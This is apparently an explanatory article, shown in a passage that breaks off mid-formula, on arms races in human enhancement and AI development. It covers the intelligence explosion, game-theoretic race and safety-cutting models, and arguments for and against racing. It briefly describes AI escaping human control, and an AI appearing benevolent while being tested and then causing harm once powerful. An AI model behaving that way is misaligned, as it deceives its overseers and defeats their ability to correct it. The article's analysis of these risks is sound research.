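# Arms races in human enhancement and runaway artificial intelligence: remedies and their feasibility

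## What are the two races, and what is runaway AI?

An arms race is a competition in which rivals keep building up their strength because each fears the other's lead. Britain and Germany raced to build battleships before the First World War, and the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Human enhancement and artificial intelligence could produce similar races. Drugs, genetics and implants may raise human abilities beyond their ordinary range, and a country or a parent may feel pressure to use them because others will. Artificial intelligence may become able to improve itself, and a state or a company may feel pressure to build stronger systems because a competitor could build them first. In both cases, each rival may be afraid to hold back alone, even though all of them might be better off if they held back together.

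### Human enhancement

Human enhancement means using drugs, genetics, implants or devices to raise a person's abilities above the healthy norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) gives the usual definition in ethics, which is a little narrower. It covers biomedical interventions that improve the body or mind beyond what health requires, but not external tools. Military writers tend to include the tools. For example, *Augmentation Nation* (Davis, Dajee and Bhayana, 2025), a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, lists about twenty technologies, including powered exoskeletons.

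Their list has examples of each main type. The drug modafinil, which doctors prescribe for narcolepsy, can keep a healthy person alert. Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that descendants inherit the change. A brain-computer interface, which is sometimes implanted, picks up brain signals and turns them into commands for a machine.

Whether any of these is an enhancement depends on how it is used. Growth hormone is a treatment for a child whose body makes too little of it and an enhancement for a child with normal levels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that developers of even the most exotic enhancement can almost always justify their research by some medical use, so rules that single out "enhancement technologies" are likely to fail.

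Davis and colleagues set the threshold for enhancement above the healthy norm, at the limit of human biological potential. They call any improvement below that limit "optimization". By their definition, a drug that only restores a tired soldier's alertness does not enhance the soldier.

### Runaway AI and the intelligence explosion

Runaway AI is AI that improves itself or its successors so fast that people can no longer direct or stop it. The idea depends on a feedback loop called an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

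The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", but attached a condition that later quotations often drop. The machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", according to the full passage reproduced in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*. Humans could still govern a fast intelligence explosion if the machine met this condition, but otherwise the result would be runaway AI. Good wanted the machine built despite this risk, and his paper opens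 by claiming that human survival depends on building it early.

Good had already connected the idea with rivalry between states. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he supposed that the first two such machines might be American and Russian. He expected them to merge rather than fight, and thought that sooner or later there should be only one, under United Nations control. The same essay touches on human enhancement. Good wrote that if machine intelligence had a ceiling, the main hope of explosive progress in science would lie in specially bred men and women, and he cited a 1961 article on breeding geniuses titled "The absolute weapon". He thought such a ceiling unlikely, and guessed that the machines would arrive in 1978.

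The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), restated the argument as premises that a critic can attack one at a time. Chalmers writes "AI" for artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human, "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The premises are these:

1. There will be AI before long.
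2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. Chalmers allows centuries for "before long" and decades for "soon after". Every step holds only "absent defeaters", which is an important condition.

The third premise contains Good's reasoning. It depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more capable than its maker, the forty-ninth is more than 100 times as capable as the starting point. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% (Chalmers's illustration of diminishing returns), capability levels off about 21% above the start and there is no explosion. Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but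 finds the thesis plausible. He also shows that the argument doesn't need a notion of general intelligence. A single self-amplifying skill, such as programming, would be enough, provided that other important abilities rise with it.

The programming version is closest to present practice. AI coding agents are now crucial to AI engineering, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think this is arguably an early stage of the explosion. They also cite doubters, including the philosopher David Thorstad, and the objection that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change an economy. That objection is stronger against forecasts of sudden economic growth than against the loop inside AI research, where much of the product is software.

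Chalmers also considered whether brain enhancement could lead to an intelligence explosion, since people with better brains might find better ways to improve brains. He expected this to be at best a first stage, because living tissue limits how fast a mind can work.

A defeater, as Chalmers uses the term, is anything that keeps intelligent beings or machines from using their capacity to create more intelligent ones. Situational defeaters are unfavorable circumstances, such as a war or an energy shortage. Motivational defeaters are reasons people might choose not to build what they could. Most may simply not want to, or some may stop the others by law, money or force. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely. But when he raised the subject at West Point, the US Army's academy, the cadets and staff agreed that their government would not try to prevent such AI, because prevention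 would only make it more likely that a foreign power built it first. Fear of a rival can thus remove the restraint that would otherwise stop an intelligence explosion. Chalmers wrote that one might therefore expect an AI arms race once the stakes become clear.

### What makes a competition an arms race

Technological competition begins to resemble an arms race when the gains depend on being ahead of others. A stimulant that helps a cyclist win races is of little use once every rider takes it, and they all then bear the side effects. Plenty of technological competition is harmless, however. A drug that cures insomnia helps a patient just as much no matter how many others take it. AI offers both kinds of gain, since a cure it finds can help everyone, while a military advantage helps only the side that has it.

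The other ingredient is fear. The political scientist Robert Jervis explains in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that even when states want only safety, many steps that make one state safer make others less safe. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy strong enough for that could also raid other states' coasts and cut off their trade, and no higher authority could guarantee that it would not.

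Jervis also reprints a British army memorandum of 1903 about a railway toward the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author favored building after considering what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, but did not discuss what would happen if neither did.

The fear could arise before superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) exists. Some writers think whoever develops it first could take over the world, and Rendall and colleagues argue that even the possibility risks setting off an intense security dilemma.

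### Two games

Game theory distinguishes two situations that can look the same from outside. In the tables below, each side either holds back or races. The numbers rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's number first and B's second. The rankings follow Jervis's orders of preference.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side's favorite outcome is to race while the other holds back:

| | B holds back | B races |
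|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A does better by racing. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. A promise doesn't change these payoffs, so even if A believes B's promise to hold back, A still does best by racing. Only changing the payoffs helps. An enforceable penalty of 2 points on racing would reduce A's payoff for racing from 4 to 2 if B holds back, and from 2 to 0 if B races, making holding back the better choice in either case.

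In a trust dilemma, each side's favorite outcome is that both hold back:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

This game is also called the stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who can trap a stag together but lose it if one of them runs off after a rabbit. A now does best by matching B, so its choice depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, and we treat the ranks as amounts, holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, on average. Racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above one half. A promise can raise *p* above that threshold, and if both sides trust each other, neither has a reason to break its word.

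It may also fail to, because a side that meant to race would make the same promise, since it gets 3 instead of 2 if the other believes it. The threshold for *p* also rises as being left behind becomes more harmful. A hunter who will starve without a meal today may go after the rabbit even if he trusts his companions. If the 1 is replaced with −8, to stand for conquest rather than inconvenience, *p* has to exceed 10/11, or about 91%, before holding back is the better bet. Jervis considers this fear of being exploited the strongest force behind the security dilemma.

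Jervis notes that racing is the only rational choice in a prisoner's dilemma played once, but that the game comes to resemble the stag hunt if the sides play indefinitely, because a side that cheats can expect the other to retaliate later. The threat of retaliation is a weaker deterrent when one round might decide the race permanently.

People disagree about which table fits a real race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) treats the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983) argues that both games are usually inadequate models of relations between states.

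### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The nuclear race is the natural precedent, and people have long drawn a pessimistic lesson from it. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, noted that some who expected an intelligence explosion thought regulation would fail because jurisdictions compete, and pointed to failed efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) looked more closely at how the nuclear and AI races differ.

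One difference is that a small lead might matter more in an intelligence explosion than in a race for nuclear weapons or military drones. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and the United States did not turn its four-year lead into a lasting monopoly. A modest lead in drones would not upset the balance of power either, since a state slightly behind could still deter an attack with older weapons. But an intelligence explosion would speed up the invention of everything else, so a rival only a few months behind could be many generations behind in technology. A gap that wide might let the leader safely disarm even a nuclear-armed opponent.

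Another is that developing AI is itself dangerous. Manhattan Project scientists considered whether a nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere, but concluded from rough calculations that this was extremely improbable; the more formal analysis came after the tests. The nuclear record therefore shows little about whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon to avoid a global catastrophe, a choice they might face with AI. Shulman and Armstrong warn that a system could appear benevolent while it is weak and being tested, then do great harm once it is powerful. More computing power would let AI systems work faster or in greater numbers, but would also make detailed human supervision infeasible. Because everyone shares the danger but only the first to succeed gets the prize, the race favors the competitors who worry least.

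Compliance is also harder to check than with nuclear weapons, which require rare materials and large, recognizable equipment. Shulman and Armstrong thought AI research required only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to watch scientists and machines across whole countries. Punishment might also come too late, because a state that had secretly set off an intelligence explosion could withstand any later sanctions. The point about inspection is now the most dated part of the comparison. Katzke and Futerman expect the first superintelligence project to need so many resources that only rich states with AI laboratories, data centers and chip factories could attempt it. Facilities on that scale are hard to hide, even if the work inside them can be concealed.

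Shulman and Armstrong concluded that states would gain more from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to coordinate. The world can tolerate one more nuclear power, because deterrence is fairly stable and the existing powers protect their allies. An AI capable of an intelligence explosion would endanger every state as soon as someone built it. But AI could also bring enormous gains in health and wealth, and governments would find it hard to give those up to avoid a danger that still looked distant. Proposed remedies for such races include bans, company pledges, binding rules, smaller rewards for winning, treaties, verification and deterrence.

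## Why would rivals cut safety to arrive first?

A developer that stops to test its AI gives rivals time to get ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) reduces this problem to a short mathematical model, which several later models extend.

### The basic model

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, which reflects its skill and resources, and each chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner avoids disaster with probability equal to its own safety level, so if it chose 0.8, there is a 20% chance of disaster. A disaster hurts every team equally.

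A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

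Now suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ. How careful it can afford to be depends on what the laggard would do in response to the leader's safety level, *s*:

- The laggard can accept defeat. The leader succeeds with probability *s*, so this is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the laggard.
- The laggard can overtake. It has to make up the gap by skipping precautions, so its own safety level must be slightly below *s* − Δ. That is also its chance of success, so overtaking is worth almost *s* − Δ.

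The laggard accepts defeat if (1 − *e*)*s* is at least as large as *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it sets its safety to its lead divided by enmity, Δ/*e*, capped at 1. This is the formula Armstrong and colleagues give.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can raise safety to 0.6 without being overtaken, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. At 0.8, the laggard would overtake, because accepting defeat would be worth 0.4 to it (half of 0.8), while overtaking with a safety level just under 0.5 would be worth almost 0.5. At 0.6, both options are worth 0.3, so the laggard has no reason to overtake.

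The trailing team never wins this race, but the leader limits its precautions because the other team is ready to overtake it. This can happen even if nobody is reckless by temperament. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams could reach the same point gradually, with each cutting its precautions a little in response to the other.

### More teams and more information

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, differences in capability usually settle the race and skipping precautions gains a team little. They then compare teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and µ is 2:

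| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in every row, and the reason is simplest in the top row. A small cut in safety hurts a team only if it would have won anyway, and with five equally placed teams that chance is only one in five. The same cut improves its chance of winning by as much as it would in a two-team race, so a team with more rivals has less to lose by cutting safety.

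However, extra teams can make the race safer if teams know only their own capability and µ is high. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%. Only weak teams cut safety under these conditions, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

Surprisingly, knowledge of the teams' capabilities can raise the risk. Two teams that know nothing take full precautions in this example, because each has an even chance of winning and doesn't want to spoil a victory it might get anyway. If both know each other's capability and the gap is narrow, the laggard could take the lead by cutting safety slightly, so the leader has to cut first. In three out of four races where both teams have this knowledge, the lead is too small for complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning that the teams would be better off not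 knowing. When enmity and µ are both low, however, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own.

Enmity affects the risk in both of the lower rows. Halving it to 0.5 in the two-team race cuts the risk from 42% to 23% if teams know everything, and from 33% to 19% if they know only their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought rivals could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging their projects. They thought µ would be harder to change because it depends mostly on the technology, but suggested steering research toward approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage.

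### Races that luck can decide

The highest score always wins in the basic model, but research is rarely so predictable. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. They model two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. Each state's performance, *k*, is again its capability minus its safety level, and the first state wins with probability

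exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)].

The number *m* is the race's decisiveness, which is how reliably better performance wins. A performance lead of 0.3 gives a state a 57% chance of winning when *m* is 1 and a 95% chance when *m* is 10. When *m* is 0, each state has a 50% chance regardless of performance. As *m* grows without limit, luck disappears, and Emery-Xu and colleagues get the earlier result that the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity.

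More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because rivals are tempted to cut precautions only if the extra speed is likely to change who wins. Decisiveness also affects whether information does harm. Two states that learn each other's capabilities may relax if they find they are far apart, or cut corners if they find they are close. In a highly decisive race between hostile states, the second effect can outweigh the first, making public knowledge riskier than private knowledge. When luck matters more, public knowledge is safer. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the order switches when *m* is 6. Because the information hazard arises only in some races, it is a poor general argument for secrecy.

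Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning them out "like sausages". The United States rushed to build its own, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviets had four. Better information might have slowed that race, but it sped up the race to launch satellites. When the Soviets launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, it revealed a close contest, and President Eisenhower gave a delayed American satellite project new priority. These cases show how beliefs about a rival can speed up a race, but they are weaker evidence that rivals cut safety, since a country can build more missiles without building them carelessly.

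The basic model also assumes that only the winner's precautions affect safety. In reality, the eventual loser may run dangerous tests during the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous as safety depends more on the loser's precautions. Each state bears the full loss of speed from its own caution but gets only part of the benefit, because the other side's carelessness can still cause a disaster.

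### More firms and fewer resources for each

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry as a whole devotes more of it to speed and less to safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

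When the number of firms passes a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has become a bad bet for them. According to Dziuda, in a summary by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

A simple example with invented numbers shows how racing can be rational. Suppose four equal firms are racing to build AGI, and there is a 60% chance that it causes a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gains 100. A firm that races has a 25% chance of being first and a 40% chance that the result is safe, so its expected gain is 10. Its expected loss from catastrophe is 60, so racing is worth −50. If it drops out and the others carry on at the same risk, it gets −60. All four would prefer that nobody built AGI, which would leave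 them at 0.

The critical number also determines whether extra money raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. It also lowers the risk when there are few firms, because they can afford more safety work, but raises it when there are many. Restricting resources could therefore backfire if there are only a few competitors.

### When rivals can watch and respond

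Firms can watch each other for years and change course, so a single choice of safety level describes them poorly. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (top speed). Safety research and institutions advance at a fixed speed, *g*, between those limits. There is no danger while safety keeps up with both firms' capabilities. Once either firm's capability gets ahead, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any moment. The hazard (the rate at which disaster strikes) can rise as the gap widens. A firm's profit rises with its own capability, at a rate α, and falls as its rival's capability grows, at a lower rate β.

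The outcome depends on how high the hazard is. Take the values in one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with α at 2, β at 1 and *g* at one half, and assume for simplicity that the hazard is constant once a firm gets ahead of safety:

- Below 0.5, which is (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is better for both firms than keeping pace with safety. A firm would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back.
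- Between 0.5 and 1, both firms do better if they pace together, but each does best to race if it expects the other to race regardless. Either outcome can last.
- Above 1, which is (1 − *g*)α, unlimited racing can't last. A leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

In the middle range, firms face a trust dilemma. A leader that slows down alone is safe only briefly, loses its lead and then faces the same danger as before. In an example with a hazard equivalent to 0.9, slowing down alone lowers the leader's expected profits by about 1.5% compared with racing from the start. A firm that expects nothing in return may therefore reject restraint even when the sacrifice is small.

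In the low range, the firms have no dilemma, because both want to race. But Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own lost profits when they call a risk low, so a risk worth taking for two companies could be far too high for everyone else. They note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about losses to society. A leader that is already far beyond what safety research can handle may also keep racing, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

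Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm sees only the models its rival has released, after a fixed delay. If the delay is six months and safety advances at half of top speed, a firm that secretly races can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. When the hazard is in the middle range, pacing then survives only if the delay is short enough. Outside that range the length of the delay makes no difference, because pacing fails when the hazard is low and survives when it is high enough.

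Hidden information is therefore harmful here, although Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance could be protective. In their model, a team that knows the gap can work out how much safety it must give up to win, and the race is over before anyone can retaliate. When teams choose repeatedly, seeing a rival's progress allows them to retaliate.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines trust more directly, in a model where a firm that stops developing can't start again. Each firm thinks its rival might be one that never stops. If trust is low enough, both firms race until disaster is certain. At intermediate levels, they may stop at once or race to disaster, and with high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Detecting sooner that a rival has stopped doesn't always help, because each firm may then wait for proof that the other has stopped, when both would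 otherwise have stopped immediately.

Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well. Their answers fit a trust dilemma, but neither man had to give anything up to say this.

### Does safety slow development, and does the winner take all?

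The argument that rivals will cut safety to arrive first depends on a trade-off between safety and speed. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that this trade-off can exist even when safety work speeds up development, because other work may speed it up more. If a month of safety engineering brings a product forward by a week, and a month of other engineering brings it forward by two, a company in a hurry will choose the other engineering. The argument fails where safety work is the quicker route to a product, for example because customers won't buy a system that often goes wrong.

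*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) gives a reason to expect the trade-off between safety and speed to get worse. The first widely used AI products made output that a person can check in seconds, such as chat replies, images and short pieces of code. AI agents now take on longer and more important tasks, and checking their work takes scarce human time. A company that skips the checks saves that time, while other people bear much of the risk.

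The other big assumption is that one winner takes all. The basic model partly captures this through enmity, because a team that expects to share in a rival's success loses less by coming second. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses that feature to show that a promise to donate very large profits can make a race safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gets a similar result in an illustrative model of three labs, where making the contest half as decisive cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. A more evenly shared prize weakens the pressure to cut safety but doesn't remove it, because rivals can race even without a single winner. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms earn profits throughout, and they still race if the hazard is low or trust is lacking.

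A large lead may also be less reassuring than the basic model suggests, because it lets the leader take its time but doesn't stop a desperate rival from rushing. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of this research found that a wider gap lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high.

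### Evidence from experiments and companies

Two experiments published in 2026 test how players behave in a simplified AI race. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, people and AI language models play companies that choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moves a company forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average, so a company that always chooses the unsafe option would finish 4.5 steps ahead, on average, of one that never does. The company in front at the end wins a prize, but every unsafe choice raises a company's risk of losing everything it has earned. The language models tended toward extreme strategies, and people's choices varied more.

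*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that the danger comes from the team that is behind. This agrees with the theory, in which the trailing team has the most to gain from skipping precautions. It also suggests that a race may become less safe as soon as one side pulls ahead, even if both began carefully. However, laboratory games can't reproduce the stakes of a real race. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, a setback ruins only the company that took the risk, so players may behave differently from developers whose failures would hurt everyone.

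The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that real companies that invest heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages" against those that put speed first. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, go further and list the pressure to release systems before adequate testing among the forces that make every kind of AI risk worse. Both claims are about incentives. Showing that competition shortened the testing of a particular model would require knowing how long the company tested it, how thorough the tests were and why it stopped, because either better automation or a rival's release date could shorten testing.

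Companies also have reasons other than competition to test too little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that much of the harm from AI falls on third parties and can be hard to trace to its source, so a company may underinvest in safety even without a close rival. *Racing to Ruin* similarly warns that a monopolist would keep developing until the danger to its own profits outweighed the gain.

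## Is racing in a state's own interest?

The models above assume that every competitor wants to come first. Some politicians and AI developers think a state has to want this, because the winner could dominate everyone else. Their critics think even a selfish state would do better to hold back, provided its rival does too.

### The case for racing

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) divides the view it opposes into four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon; whoever controls it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the rest of the world; a country's security depends on who gets that advantage; and a rival is already racing or probably will.

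Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument for racing in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*. He warned that a country only months behind could be "permanently left behind", and that the survival of the free world was at stake. He also thought a lead could improve safety, because the leader could use part of it to work on alignment, which means making AI systems act as their designers intend, and then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. He thought a treaty between close rivals would be extremely unstable, because either could break it and reach superintelligence first.

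Hunter Ash, whom the 2026 essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes at length, argues that nuclear deterrence is a poor guide to the AI race. A country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, so it can show restraint and keep the ability to retaliate. In his view, building a superintelligence and using it are the same act, so a country that has refrained from building one has nothing to retaliate with if its rival cheats.

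Versions of this view have official support in the United States. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI, and the White House's AI plan of July 2025 called it imperative that America and its allies win the race. President Trump has since declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall and colleagues report. Industry leaders have also argued for racing. In 2024 Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", though he has since said he would prefer a joint pause to racing.

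Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add two arguments that don't depend on fear of a rival. AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, and delay could postpone those benefits. Alignment research may need powerful AI systems, both to study and to do some of the work, in which case slowing AI down would slow safety research too.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept the main assumptions behind racing and argue that they lead to the opposite conclusion.

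Their first premise is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The jump in military power would have to be very rapid and large enough to overcome even a nuclear deterrent. If the gains came gradually, other states would have time to build their own systems or interfere. The second premise is that states are rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and care most about their own survival. A state that didn't understand the stakes would have no reason to race.

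If both premises are true, a race invites war. A nuclear-armed state that saw its rival close to superintelligence would expect to lose its deterrent, and might attack the rival's data centers or chip factories while it still could. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways for the United States to avoid this:

- Its adversaries might not realize what superintelligence means. But then they wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either.
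- It might keep the project secret. But the buildings, energy use and staff would probably give it away.
- Its adversaries might not attack because they expect to win. But the race would then be so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

A rival that can steal a state's research can keep up with little effort. Better security doesn't solve the problem, because a rival that can't steal the research has more reason to attack.

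The premises also make loss of control more dangerous and more likely. An AI system that could defeat any army could also defeat its maker's army. AI would have to improve extremely fast to give one state a decisive lead, which would leave developers little time to test whether methods that control one system also control a much stronger one.

Finally, winning the race could destroy the winner's own political order, which in the American case is the liberal democracy that supporters of racing want to defend. The few people in charge of a superintelligence would have as great an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup far more likely to succeed. A hurried, secret project would also give the public little chance to set limits.

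Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. This follows only if the dangers outweigh the prize even for a state that races alone. The risks of war and a coup apply to a lone racer. It is less clear that the risk of losing control does, because a state with no rival close behind could slow down, as Aschenbrenner recommends.

### The triple risk

In an October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues also warn of war and loss of control. Their third risk is that the United States might lose the race.

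Rendall and colleagues are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a state would start a war to prevent superintelligence. Leaders may dismiss the idea as science fiction, and would hesitate to attack a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But they describe ways a race could cause war even if superintelligence would not be decisive. AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles, so both sides might expect to win a war. A state that wrongly believed its nuclear forces were vulnerable might also fire them early in a crisis.

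Rendall and colleagues also raise practical objections to Aschenbrenner's plan. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, then either intimidate China into accepting a safety regime or disarm it with tolerable losses. The United States would also have to want such a regime, and they think the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment.

### When would self-interest favor a pause?

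Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reduce the question to one inequality. Two equally capable countries each choose normal or accelerated development. Coming first is worth *A* and coming second is worth *B*. If either country accelerates, both bear an expected cost, *c*, from the added danger. A country that keeps to normal speed while the other accelerates comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, and is worthwhile if

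(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

For example, suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2. Accelerating alone then brings an expected gain of 24. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is less than 24 and a trust dilemma if it is more.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply similar reasoning to a moratorium on superintelligence. Each of two states either races or pauses. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its superintelligence. A state that pauses takes full precautions, which slow it down but remove this risk. It can still win, so pausing here means arriving later rather than giving up. The payoffs are as follows:

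- A state that wins safely gets 1.
- If its rival wins safely, it gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. When *W* is 1, the loser gets nothing.
- If the winner loses control, both states get −*C*. When *C* is 3, this disaster is three times as bad as a safe win is good.

A state's chance of winning depends on each state's capability, on which states race, and on σ, the uncertainty about the technology. When σ is low, a small advantage is usually enough to win.

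Take two equally capable states, with *W* at 1, σ at 0.1 and *C* at 3. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to 82%. The formulas of Roussel and colleagues then give these expected payoffs, with A's first:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.19, 0.33 |
| A races | 0.33, −0.19 | −0.03, −0.03 |

The 0.33 is the average payoff for a state that races alone. It wins 82% of the time, and a win has an 85% chance of yielding 1 and a 15% chance of yielding −3, which averages 0.40. 82% of 0.40 is 0.33. The state would get 0.50 if both paused, so it has no reason to race if it trusts its rival to pause. But if its rival races, racing too is better than pausing. This is a trust dilemma, and each state should pause if it thinks the other is more than about 48% likely to pause.

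If *C* is below about 1.6, each state does best to race, whatever the other does. If *C* is above about 8.9, each does best to pause, whatever the other does. Between those values, each does best to match the other's choice.

Restraint is easier when the prize is smaller or uncertainty is greater. Lowering the prize, *W*, from 1 to 0.7 reduces the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9. Keeping *W* at 1 but setting the uncertainty, σ, to 0.2 reduces them to about 0.8 and 2.2.

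A lead can make agreement harder. Suppose *C* is still 3, *W* is 1 and σ is 0.1, but one state is ahead by 0.2, which gives it an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice. The leader does best to pause, even if the laggard races. The laggard does best to race, since racing against a pausing leader raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. A lead can therefore give its holder room for caution, as Aschenbrenner argues, but doesn't restrain the laggard.

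The model is kind to moratoriums because it assumes that a pause removes the whole risk and costs neither state its chance at the prize. If alignment research needs more powerful systems to study, a pause would achieve less. And if a pause means giving up superintelligence altogether, it is a bigger sacrifice. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes this harsher assumption. In its model, a state that builds alone is certain to come first, while mutual restraint is worth 0. Restraint is then better if the chance of disaster exceeds

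value of winning / (value of winning + harm of disaster).

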